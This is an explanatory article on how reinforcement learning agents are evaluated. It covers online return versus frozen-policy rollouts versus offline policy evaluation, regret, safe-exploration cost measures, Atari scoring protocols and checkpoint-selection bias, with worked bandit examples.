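# Online evaluation and offline policy evaluation in reinforcement learning: which metric answers which question

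## What is being judged, a learning agent or a fixed policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a robot arm or a stream of website visitors, is its environment. After each action, the agent sees the reward that followed but not what the other actions would have brought, so it has to try them, and some turn out badly.

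An evaluator can add up the reward an agent receives while it is still learning, mistakes included, or stop the learning and measure how well the learned policy performs from then on. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) distinguished the quality of a learned policy from the quality of the learning in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field. They noted that an algorithm that quickly approaches the best behavior may incur needlessly large penalties on the way, and that a slower one may finish with more total reward.

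### Policies and their value

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode.

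The probability of a trajectory is a product, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out step by step:

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(r₀, s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here s, a and r are the state, action and reward. The policy determines the factors marked π, and the environment determines the rest. Two policies in the same environment therefore differ only in the π factors, so data from one can carry information about the other.

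The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 at the exit of a maze and γ is 0.99, an agent that gets out in 15 steps earns a return of 0.86 and one that needs 17 steps earns 0.84. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs, so its value J(π) is the expected, or average, return when the agent follows π from the start.

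A value means little unless the horizon and the discount are specified. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses once among three routes. Over five steps, the routes yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. Over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, the same routes yield discounted totals of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third is best by long-run average reward per step.

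### A learning algorithm is a sequence of policies

A policy as just defined stays the same however long it runs. A learning algorithm is the procedure that replaces it as experience comes in. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a compact definition for tasks with episodes: the algorithm is a collection of functions, one per episode, and the function for episode k takes everything observed in the first k − 1 episodes and returns the policy πₖ for the next one. One run thus yields a sequence π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. (Many algorithms change the policy after every step, which makes the sequence longer but not different in kind.)

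A second run produces a different sequence of policies, because luck in the early rewards changes the later policies. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish the agent, which is a single run, from the algorithm that produces it. They compare the agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm, with its settings fixed, to the rat's subspecies. One rat's time through a maze is poor evidence about the subspecies. When they ran the same algorithm 30 times on a simple maze, the best and worst runs performed very differently.

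The policies in the sequence have to both exploit, by taking the action that looks best so far, and explore, by taking other actions to learn about them. A simple example is the ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. So the policy that acts during learning is usually not the one the agent would recommend if learning stopped, which is normally the greedy policy without the random actions.

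### Three measurements

**Online return** is the reward an agent receives while it learns. Over K episodes, its expected total is E[J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_K)], where each term includes the effect of that policy's exploration. Patterson and colleagues summarize it by averaging over the whole learning curve. In their demonstration, an agent happened to find a maze's exit early on, in just under 200 steps, then took so long in the next episode that its return was effectively zero. By the end, it reliably got out in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of 0.84 to 0.86. Its average over the run was 0.827, which is lower because it includes the slow early episodes.

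That average is taken over steps rather than episodes, which affects how fast an agent appears to learn. An agent might spend 9,999 steps of its first episode mapping the environment and then behave almost perfectly in its second. On a chart with one point per episode, it would look like a very fast learner, even though another agent could have finished a hundred short episodes in the same number of steps.

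**Rollout evaluation** measures one policy from the sequence. The experimenter freezes the policy, runs it in the environment for fresh episodes and averages the returns to estimate its J. The agent learns nothing from these episodes, and their rewards do not count toward its online return. Repeating this at intervals produces a learning curve that can look much like a curve of online returns, but Patterson and colleagues warn in an appendix that the two curves depict fundamentally different problems. The online curve shows how well the agent balanced exploration and exploitation. The rollout curve shows how a fixed policy would perform after that many steps of learning if the rewards earned during those steps did not count, so an agent judged only by rollouts has no reason to limit its exploration.

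Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) say in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* that most papers in the field report rollouts. They plotted both rollout and online returns for the widely used algorithms SAC and DQN, over 30 and 50 runs. The rollout curves were smoother and higher. The gap was modest, but they expect a much larger one where a single exploratory action can throw the agent off course. They give the example of an agent that learns to dose chemicals in a water treatment plant while running the plant. Its greedy policy never controls the plant by itself, so rollouts of that policy do not reflect the costs the plant incurs. If an exploratory action damages equipment, the damage shows up only in the online return.

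**Offline policy evaluation** (OPE, also short for off-policy evaluation) estimates the value of a policy without running it. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) defines it as estimating the mean reward of one policy from historical data generated by a potentially different policy. The policy being evaluated is called the target policy, and the one that collected the data is called the logging policy or, in many papers, the behavior policy. Some methods reweight the logged rewards by how likely the target policy was to take the same actions, and others fit a model of the rewards.

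OPE is most needed where trying out a poor policy would be expensive, dangerous or unethical, as in medicine, but commercial platforms use it too. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a streaming service that keeps revising the recommendation at the top of its home page. The service checks each candidate policy against its historical logs before any live test.

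Rollouts and OPE both estimate J(π), but from different data. A perfect OPE method would give the same value as the average return over infinitely many rollouts. Online return is a different quantity, so better statistical methods will not make it match the other two.

### "Online" and "offline"

The terms "online" and "offline" do not consistently mark this distinction. Patterson and colleagues call rollout results "offline returns" because learning is switched off while the policy runs. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, call the same procedure "online". *NeoRL* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for that field, runs each trained policy for 1,000 episodes, averages the returns and labels the result "online evaluation". *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes evaluation as online and training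 as offline, using "offline" to mean without access to the environment.

A third usage comes from recommender systems. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) defines online evaluation as observing real users on a live platform, and offline evaluation as using only historical data. The standard live test is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current system or a candidate. If both systems stay fixed during the test, it is rollout evaluation with people as the environment. Douglas and colleagues class the A/B test as on-policy evaluation because the policy being evaluated collects its own data.

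Two facts about a procedure settle which measurement it is: whether learning continues, and whether the policy under judgement acts in the environment.

| Measurement | Does learning continue? | Does the policy act in the environment? | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online return | Yes | Yes | online performance, online evaluation |
| Rollout evaluation | No | Yes | offline return, online evaluation, on-policy evaluation |
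| Offline policy evaluation | No | No | off-policy evaluation, offline evaluation |

"Online evaluation" appears in two rows of the table. The table also omits the case of a learning algorithm judged from logged data alone, which is difficult because a log contains rewards only for the actions that were taken.

Loose wording has caused practical problems. Jackson and colleagues point out that in many papers on offline methods, researchers tuned the settings by running candidate policies in the environment, often without reporting how many runs they used. The published scores therefore reflect different amounts of access to the environment and often can't be compared.

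### Two agents that trade places

A bandit problem, which has only one state, can show how far the measures diverge. In this example, the agent chooses between two actions, the first of which succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. The agent does not know these numbers and has 1,000 rounds. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) makes a distinction that is useful here, between the choices the agent makes each round and the recommendation it gives at the end.

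Agent U alternates between the two actions throughout and then recommends the one with the better average. Agent G tries each action 10 times, commits to whichever did better (tossing a coin if they tie) and recommends that action at the end.

U takes each action 500 times and collects a total reward of about 500 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.4 = 500. With that much data on both actions, the chance that it recommends the wrong one is below one in a billion. Its final policy is worth 0.600 per round, the best possible.

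G has much less evidence. After ten trials of each action, the better one averages 6 successes and the worse one 4, a difference small enough for chance to erase easily. The worse action comes out strictly ahead with probability 0.128, and the two tie with probability 0.117. G picks the worse action in half the ties, so it chooses wrongly with probability about 0.186. It collects about 10 in the 20 trial rounds and an average of 0.814 × 0.6 + 0.186 × 0.4, or about 0.563, in each of the other 980, for a total of about 562 over all 1,000 rounds. The value of its final policy is also about 0.563 per round.

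| | Reward collected over 1,000 rounds | Value of the final policy, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent U | about 500 | about 0.600 |
| Agent G | about 562 | about 0.563 |

G has the higher online return, and U has the more valuable final policy. G's figures are averages over many runs, and no single run matches them. In roughly four runs out of five, G picks the better action, collects about 598 and ends with a policy worth 0.6. In the rest, it collects about 402 and ends with a policy worth 0.4. Someone who watched one run of each agent would most likely see G collect more reward than U and both end with equally good policies.

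U's log contains 500 rounds of each action, so an analyst can use it for OPE. Averaging the 500 rewards from the first action estimates the value of the policy "always take the first action" with a standard error of about 0.02, without running any new rounds. G's log has only ten rounds of the action it dropped, so an estimate of that action's value would be much less precise.

The textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms* (artint.info) recommends plotting the total reward so far against the number of steps, which shows both measures on one graph. The height of the curve is the online return, and its slope, once learning has settled down, is the quality of the policy the agent ended with. At round 1,000, G's curve is 62 higher than U's. If each agent then keeps using the action it recommended, U's curve rises faster by about 0.037 per round on average and catches up after roughly 1,650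 further rounds. Whether the agents will run for that long depends on the application. Bubeck and colleagues contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease, where the patients in the trial are the ones who need a cure, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where what matters is the product that eventually goes on sale.

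## When should an agent be judged by the reward it collects while learning?

Online return is the right measure when the reward an agent gives up while learning is a real loss to somebody. Researchers report it as a total, as an average over the learning curve, or as a shortfall from the best possible total.

### Cumulative reward, return rate and regret

**Cumulative reward** is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ over n steps. It works well when the reward measures something people already care about, such as money or patients cured, but it is of little use for comparing runs of different lengths.

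**Return rate** is the name Patterson and colleagues give to the average over the learning curve. Each step t receives the return G(t) of the whole episode it belongs to, and the return rate is

M = (G(1) + G(2) + … + G(n)) / n

The return rate counts an episode's return once for every step in the episode, so a 200-step episode has 200 equal entries in the average and a 15-step episode has 15. Suppose an agent spends 9,999 steps mapping a maze in its first episode and then needs only 15 steps in its second. If the exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, its two returns are practically 0 and 0.86. A rival that takes 100 steps every time earns 0.37 per episode. Averaged over two episodes, the mapper leads by 0.43 to 0.37. Averaged over the mapper's 10,014 steps, its return rate is about 0.001, while the rival's is still 0.37. The mapper needs roughly 7,400 more steps to catch up. Patterson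 and colleagues therefore give every agent the same budget of steps, since a fixed number of episodes would give slow agents more experience.

**Cumulative regret** is the reward lost compared with acting optimally from the first step. For a bandit whose best action has mean reward μ*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write it in two equivalent ways:

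Rₙ = nμ* − E[total mean reward of the actions chosen] = Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Tᵢ(n)]

Here Δᵢ is the gap between the best action's mean and action i's, and Tᵢ(n) is the number of times the agent chose action i. Regret is thus a count of inferior choices, each weighted by its gap. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each use of the worse action adds 0.2, so agents U and G have regrets of about 100 and 38 after 1,000 rounds. For tasks with episodes, regret is K × J(π*) minus the expected total online return over K episodes, where π* is the best policy.

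For a given task and run length, nμ* is the same for every agent, so regret and cumulative reward rank agents identically. Regret is zero when an agent's reward equals nμ*, so it also lets us measure how the shortfall grows as the run gets longer.

### How fast regret grows

If an agent keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, its regret grows linearly with the number of steps, n. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than n, so the regret per step shrinks toward zero and the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy. As n increases from 1,000 to a million, a regret of ln n rises from about 7 to 14 and a regret of √n from about 32 to 1,000, while a linear regret of 0.1n rises from 100 to 100,000.

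For a given bandit, good algorithms achieve logarithmic growth. A simple strategy called explore-then-commit shows why. The agent tries each of two actions m times, then uses the better-looking one for the rest of the run. The trials cost mΔ, and the chance of committing to the wrong action falls exponentially as m increases. So m only has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length T. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive the choice

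m = (4/Δ²) × ln(TΔ²/4)

With a gap of 0.2, this prescribes 231 trials of each action for a run of 1,000 rounds, 461 for 10,000 and 691 for 100,000. The agent then commits to the wrong action so rarely that almost all its regret comes from the trials, about 46, 92 and 138 respectively. Each tenfold increase in length adds another 46. Over 1,000 rounds, a regret of 46 is worse than G's 38, but G tries each action ten times however long the run is, and over 10,000 rounds its regret would be about 373.

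Unlike the formula, the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm does not require knowing the gap in advance. In each round t, it adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(α ln t / 2Tᵢ), where α is a constant and Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. An action with few tries has a large bonus, so the algorithm tries it again, but it mostly stops picking actions that have done poorly over many tries.

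Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that UCB's regret on any given bandit grows at most logarithmically. They also present a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins that rules out slower growth for algorithms that perform well on every bandit. For success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the theorem implies that regret grows in the long run at least as fast as about 2.5 × ln n. The regret of explore-then-commit, as set up above, grows as 20 × ln T.

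These bounds get worse as the gap shrinks, because nearly equal actions take longer to tell apart, but choosing the worse one also loses less reward. In n rounds, an agent cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√n, and n mistakes of that size add up to √n. This is why the worst-case regret over all bandits with K actions is of order √(nK). Tasks with many states are harder. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a worst-case lower bound of order √(SAdT) over T steps for Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, where d is roughly the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

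Slower regret growth is not always worth pursuing. Hardt and Recht call logarithmic regret the gold standard but observe that algorithms with √T regret tend to be more stable and robust. They also find linear regret acceptable when the difference in average reward between the options is tiny. If two advertisements differ by one click per million views, showing the worse one to a million people loses one click.

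### Where the measure fits

The clearest case is when mistakes during learning harm people. Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a trial for a severe disease, where they recommend minimizing cumulative regret because patients are being treated while the treatments are tested. They contrast this with testing a cosmetic cream, where they consider regret during the test phase irrelevant.

In the medical example, the trial also guides the treatment of later patients. If 200 people take part and 100,000 later receive the recommended treatment, raising the later patients' cure rate by one percentage point cures 1,000 more people, five times the number in the trial. Regret over the trial alone makes most sense when the disease is rare, when doctors go on adapting treatment patient by patient, or when their duty to the participants rules out giving them worse treatment to benefit later patients.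 Otherwise, the measure should include the later patients too.

Sometimes there is no separate test phase. A program that chooses advertisements for a website learns from the same page views that bring in its revenue. Patterson and colleagues point out that the lack of a test phase also makes the algorithm hard to tune. In other branches of machine learning, researchers choose settings by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Cross-validation evaluates a finished model, but here the learning itself is being evaluated, and its performance can only be seen in deployment. Patterson and colleagues suggest tuning on a collection of similar environments, but someone who controls a single physical plant may not have others to practice on.

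Online return also suits a changing environment, where a policy's value last month may not predict its value today. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi study an extreme case, the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent may set the rewards in every round. If the agent's choices are predictable, the opponent can make each chosen action a bad one and force a regret of at least n/2 over n rounds. The Exp3 algorithm avoids this by choosing at random, with higher probabilities for actions that have done well. If the opponent fixes the rewards in advance, Exp3's expected regret with K actions is at most √(2nK ln K), or about 167 over 10,000 rounds with two actions.

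When rewards change over time, an agent can have low regret and still collect much less than it could have, because regret compares it with the best single action over the whole run. Suppose that over n rounds, one action gives a reward of 1 in every round of the first half and 0 afterwards, and the other does the reverse. Either action alone collects n/2, so an agent that also collects n/2 has zero regret, although switching from the first action to the second at the halfway point would have doubled its reward. Hardt and Recht warn more generally that the comparison policy may not be very good. Cumulative reward does not depend on the choice of comparison policy.

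### Harm during learning

An agent with sublinear regret can keep making mistakes forever. Leike gives the example of an agent that picks the worse of two actions at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so its regret grows only logarithmically. Repeating a mistake forever is tolerable if the mistake is a missed click, but much less so if it is a collision.

Researchers on safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without causing serious harm, therefore usually measure harm separately from reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early suite of tasks for this purpose. Simulated robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile objects, and each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. The final policy should keep its expected cost per episode below a limit d. Its developers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration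 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a further measure for the training run as a whole, the cost rate:

cost rate = total cost during training / total number of steps

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety by the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of environment steps, so that the measure covers everything the agent did and not just its behavior in separate tests. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. The rate includes costs within the allowed limit because equal sums of cost usually represent equal amounts of risk. The paper acknowledges that a run whose costs swing wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

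Work from 2026 still measures harm throughout training but differs in what it counts. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot et al., 2026) stays closest to the original. It makes low total cost over training the primary objective of safe exploration, alongside learning a policy with high reward, and adds a second objective of avoiding policies that have low average cost but occasionally produce a trajectory with very high cost.

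*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite of simulated robot tasks, counts only the cost above the permitted amount. It averages this overshoot over training, using the evaluated cost of successive policies, and divides it by the permitted cost, so a score of 0.5 means an average overshoot of half that cost. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four safety methods compared on this measure ended training within the permitted cost, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O, which had the highest average score for learning quickly, also had the largest overshoot on most tasks. On the humanoid task, its average overshoot was more than the entire permitted cost.

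A stricter approach requires every policy the agent runs to respect the limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) combine this requirement with cumulative regret. They reason that an agent may sacrifice reward while learning but not safety, so they measure lost reward by regret and hold safety to a fixed limit. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy learned from earlier data or in a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. They prove that, with high probability, this keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the algorithm's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound. In *Off-Policy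 Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) also apply the cost limit during both data collection and deployment.

These measures can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose four agents each train for 100 episodes of equal length, with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and the policies they run have the following expected costs.

| Expected cost per episode | Total cost | Average overshoot, as a share of the limit | Every policy within the limit? |
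|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 2,500 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 and 50 alternately | 2,500 | 0.50 | No |
| 20 in 99 episodes, 500 in one | 2,480 | 0.19 | No |
| 1 in every episode | 100 | 0 | Yes |

Total cost and cost rate both make the agent with one disastrous episode look slightly safer than the agent that always stays at the limit. Overshoot reveals the disastrous episode but gives the same perfect score to agents with total costs of 100 and 2,500. Reporting total cost together with the cost of the worst episode would distinguish all four agents.

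Even the strictest rule limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same requirement to every policy and states that it does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within the limit. A policy with an expected cost of 20 could incur no cost in 98 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in each of the other two.

### Large losses, traps and unknown optima

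Regret measures only the total reward lost, so ten losses of 10 and a hundred losses of 1 both give a regret of 100. Treating these as equal is correct if the losses are small sums of money to a large company. If they are injuries, it probably isn't, and the designer can make the reward fall more steeply as the harm gets worse. The designer can also report the worst result next to the average. Patterson and colleagues recommend considering this for medicine, where very good outcomes for some patients can hide very poor ones for others, and for an agent learning to land a helicopter. They apply it to the later part of the learning curve, after the rapid early improvement, so it would not by itself reveal a crash in the first hour.

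Averaging over runs can hide large losses too. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB's regret is usually close to its logarithmic average, but that the probability of a run with linear regret falls only polynomially with the number of rounds. An algorithm that does not know the run's length in advance essentially cannot make such runs exponentially rare.

Traps, which an agent cannot escape once it enters them, are a deeper problem for regret. Leike describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In the first environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever, and in the second the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot find out safely. If it always starts with α, its regret after m steps is m in the first environment and 0 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected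 regret is m/2 in both. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments, so this guarantee cannot distinguish a careful learner from a reckless one. Once an agent is in a trap where its actions cannot change the reward, its behavior there also has no effect on its regret.

The standard theoretical reply is to assume that mistakes are recoverable. In Leike's version, an agent may follow even the worst policy for a long time before switching to the best one, but the value it loses by switching late must shrink toward zero as time goes on. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, Leike proves that an agent whose policy becomes optimal in the long run has sublinear regret. But the assumption excludes permanent injury and wrecked equipment, which are among the main reasons for measuring performance during learning. Forbidding all irreversible actions does not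 help either because, as Ray and colleagues object, it rules out good ones as well as bad ones.

Prior knowledge is a more practical answer. SOOPER's cautious policy gives it a known way to stay safe before it has learned anything. In Leike's example, the equivalent would be knowing from the start that one of the two actions is harmless. Such knowledge changes the problem the agent faces but not the regret formula.

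Regret requires knowing how much the best policy would earn, which is rarely possible outside a simulator or a problem simple enough to solve exactly. This unknown optimum cancels out when comparing agents on the same task, but it is needed to judge how much room for improvement remains. Tomilin and colleagues use a substitute in their score for learning speed, dividing the area under each reward curve by the best final return that any of the compared safety methods achieved on the task. They caution that the score is only relative. Adding a better method to the comparison lowers the scores of all the others, although their behavior has not changed. A cost limit avoids this problem because people set it in advance, and an agent's compliance does not depend on how well the best possible agent would have done.

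## When should the policy be frozen and judged alone?

Rollout evaluation is the right measure when an agent learns in a simulator or a laboratory and its finished policy then goes into use unchanged. A simulated robot arm can drop ten thousand connectors before it learns to plug one in, and nobody has to pay for them. The manufacturer that installs the policy cares how often it will succeed from then on, which is what J(π) measures. (The gap between this value and that of the best policy is called simple regret.)

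If the agent keeps learning after installation, rollouts describe only its starting point. If the simulator differs from the factory, simulated rollouts estimate the policy's value in the wrong environment. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. The simplest way is to run the policy in the simulator and in the real setting under matching conditions, measure the average difference and subtract it from the simulated score. A simulator that always scores policies five points too high does little harm once the tester knows the size of the error.

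### Running the evaluation

The experimenter first freezes the policy by saving a copy, called a checkpoint, and then decides whether it should keep exploring during the test. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of robot policies, adds exploration noise during training and removes it for the tests. On Atari games, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, only reduce the share of random actions, from 1% at the end of training to 0.1% in the tests. Their example is Breakout, where the player has to press the fire button to launch a new ball after losing a life. A deterministic policy that picks another action at that point will keep picking it, and the game stalls until a random action restarts it. The score therefore measures the policy with noise, and the same policy without noise could score far lower. The policy should have the same amount of noise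 in the test as it will have in use.

The test episodes also have to vary. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that researchers use to run Atari games, was originally deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same score. A thousand rollouts of a deterministic policy would therefore give no more information than one. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading this could be using the Brute, an algorithm that memorizes sequences of actions that have scored well. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced "sticky actions", which made the emulator ignore the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

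The meaning of the average depends on where the episodes come from. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents train on 200 levels of each game in the ProcGen suite. After training, the researchers test each agent on 100 environments drawn from those levels and 100 from the full range of levels. Only the second test shows how well the policy performs on unfamiliar levels.

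### How many episodes are enough?

The average return over n independent episodes has a standard error of s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the returns. When each episode is either a success or a failure and the success rate is p, s is √(p(1 − p)). Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, warns that for a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±30 percentage points with 10 episodes and about ±10 with 100.

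Comparing two policies takes more episodes, because both scores contain error. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and the other 63%. With n episodes each, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / n) = √(0.4731 / n)

For the gap of 0.03 to equal two standard errors, n has to be 4 × 0.4731 / 0.03², or about 2,100 episodes per policy. But the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.03 as above it, so about half of experiments that size would measure a gap smaller than two standard errors. Measuring a larger gap than that 80% of the time takes about 4,100 episodes per policy.

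Robot experiments rarely come close. A recent survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), describes a protocol with 50 rollouts per task and condition on real hardware and 200 in simulation. For success rates around 60%, two standard errors of the difference between two policies are then about 20 points on hardware and 10 in simulation. The survey also discusses an example with 20 trials per policy, in which a policy that trails by 18 points still has a more than one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

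Testers need fewer episodes if they give both policies the same starting conditions. An awkwardly placed object that makes both fail then does not affect the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the 2,100 episodes above fall to about 1,050. Testers can also use fewer episodes by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary significance test after every episode would produce too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that allows for the repeated checks. The test also accepts finer measures than success or failure, which can distinguish two policies sooner.

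All these calculations assume independent episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated factory where the robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part dropped in the third job may spoil the fourth. The paper warns that counting each job as a separate observation would understate the error, and recommends counting whole runs or correcting for the dependence. A similar problem arises when researchers claim that a robot can handle objects it has never seen. Although fifty attempts to lift one new mug provide a lot of evidence about that mug, they provide little about new objects in general.

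Thousands of rollouts of one frozen policy can give a precise estimate of its value, but not of how well the learning algorithm does on average across training runs. Suppose the true success rates of an algorithm's policies average 0.6 and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five training runs and 100 rollouts of each policy, the standard error of the algorithm's average is about 0.050. Using 1,000 rollouts per policy would lower it only to 0.045, while ten training runs with 100 rollouts each would lower it to 0.035. A company that wants to install one particular policy can ignore the variation between training runs, since it needs to know only about that policy.

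### Four ways to score an Atari agent

Researchers who agree on the game and the algorithm can still disagree on when to measure the score. Machado and colleagues compared four protocols used on Atari games.

The earliest protocol is evaluation after learning. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, switched learning off and averaged its score over 500 more. They repeated this 30 times per game. The team that introduced DQN instead tested the policy at intervals during training and ran the final evaluation on the best one. A third group used the area under the learning curve, which is proportional to the average score over the whole of training. Machado and colleagues proposed a fourth protocol, which reports the average score over the last k training episodes, with learning and exploration still on, and does the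 same at several earlier points.

This last measure is an online return, so exploration in the final episodes lowers it, but it leaves out reward the agent lost earlier in training. If the agent explores little by then and its policy is no longer changing much, the measure is close to a rollout score.

The game Centipede shows how much the choice can matter. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm they combined with hand-designed features of the screen. The scores below are averages over the 100 training episodes before each point.

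| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

Sarsa's best score is about five times DQN's. Sarsa also has the larger area under the curve. Joining the four points with straight lines gives an average of roughly 10,400 for Sarsa and 2,600 for DQN. But at the end of training, DQN's score is more than twice Sarsa's. Evaluation after learning would probably favor DQN too, since Sarsa's policy would be frozen after the collapse.

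Machado and colleagues chose to measure performance during training because they wanted agents that keep improving as they gain experience. Their measure penalizes a collapse like Sarsa's, which the best score and the area under the curve both hide. It needs no separate test phase, and the scores at earlier points show how quickly each agent learned. They objected to evaluation after learning because an agent could explore and perform badly throughout training, then start playing well only when the test began.

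That objection applies only if the agent has to perform while it learns. An engineer who needed a Centipede player could use Sarsa's policy from 100 million frames, provided they had saved and tested it, and ignore the later collapse, which would have wasted only computing time. Centipede is also an extreme case. Sarsa scored lower at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 10% of the 60 games, and the drop was statistically significant in three.

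Researchers have not settled on one protocol since then. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, stay close to the 2017 proposal, averaging over the last 10% of training with no separate evaluation. When they use the area under the curve instead, IQN and Rainbow, two of the established algorithms in their comparison, swap places in the ranking. Nagarajan and colleagues evaluate separately for 125,000 steps after every 250,000 steps of training. The ProcGen study evaluates once, at the end.

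The length of the final window can also matter. *ANO* (2026) compares two algorithms, ANO and PAPO, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. Their Atari scores are within 0.02 of each other when averaged over the last half of training or less, but ANO leads by 0.072 when the average covers all of training. There is therefore little reason to prefer either algorithm if only the finished policy matters, but ANO is the better choice if the agent will be used while it learns.

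### The best of many checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is reasonable, but on average that score overestimates the checkpoint's true performance. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 0.6, and the experimenter tests each on 25 episodes. The standard error of each score is √(0.24 / 25), or about 0.098. Some checkpoints will score above 0.6 by chance, and the highest of the 20 scores averages about 0.78. An experimenter who reports the highest score would therefore overstate the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

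The bias grows with the number of checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints, the expected best score is about 0.83, so a research team can appear to improve its algorithm just by saving the policy more often. Running more episodes per checkpoint reduces the bias. With 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes each, the expected best score is about 0.69.

The remedy, which Machado and colleagues also recommend, is a second, independent evaluation. The experimenter uses the first scores only to choose a checkpoint, then runs it on new episodes and reports the new average. In the example, this average would be 0.6 whichever checkpoint was chosen. If the checkpoints do differ, the first scores still help to find a good one, though not necessarily the best.

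Some studies choose checkpoints using the same rollouts they report as results. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle cables, picked the top three checkpoints for each policy by how often the robot reached the connector in the evaluation rollouts, and describes the results as an "optimistic, best-observed estimate".

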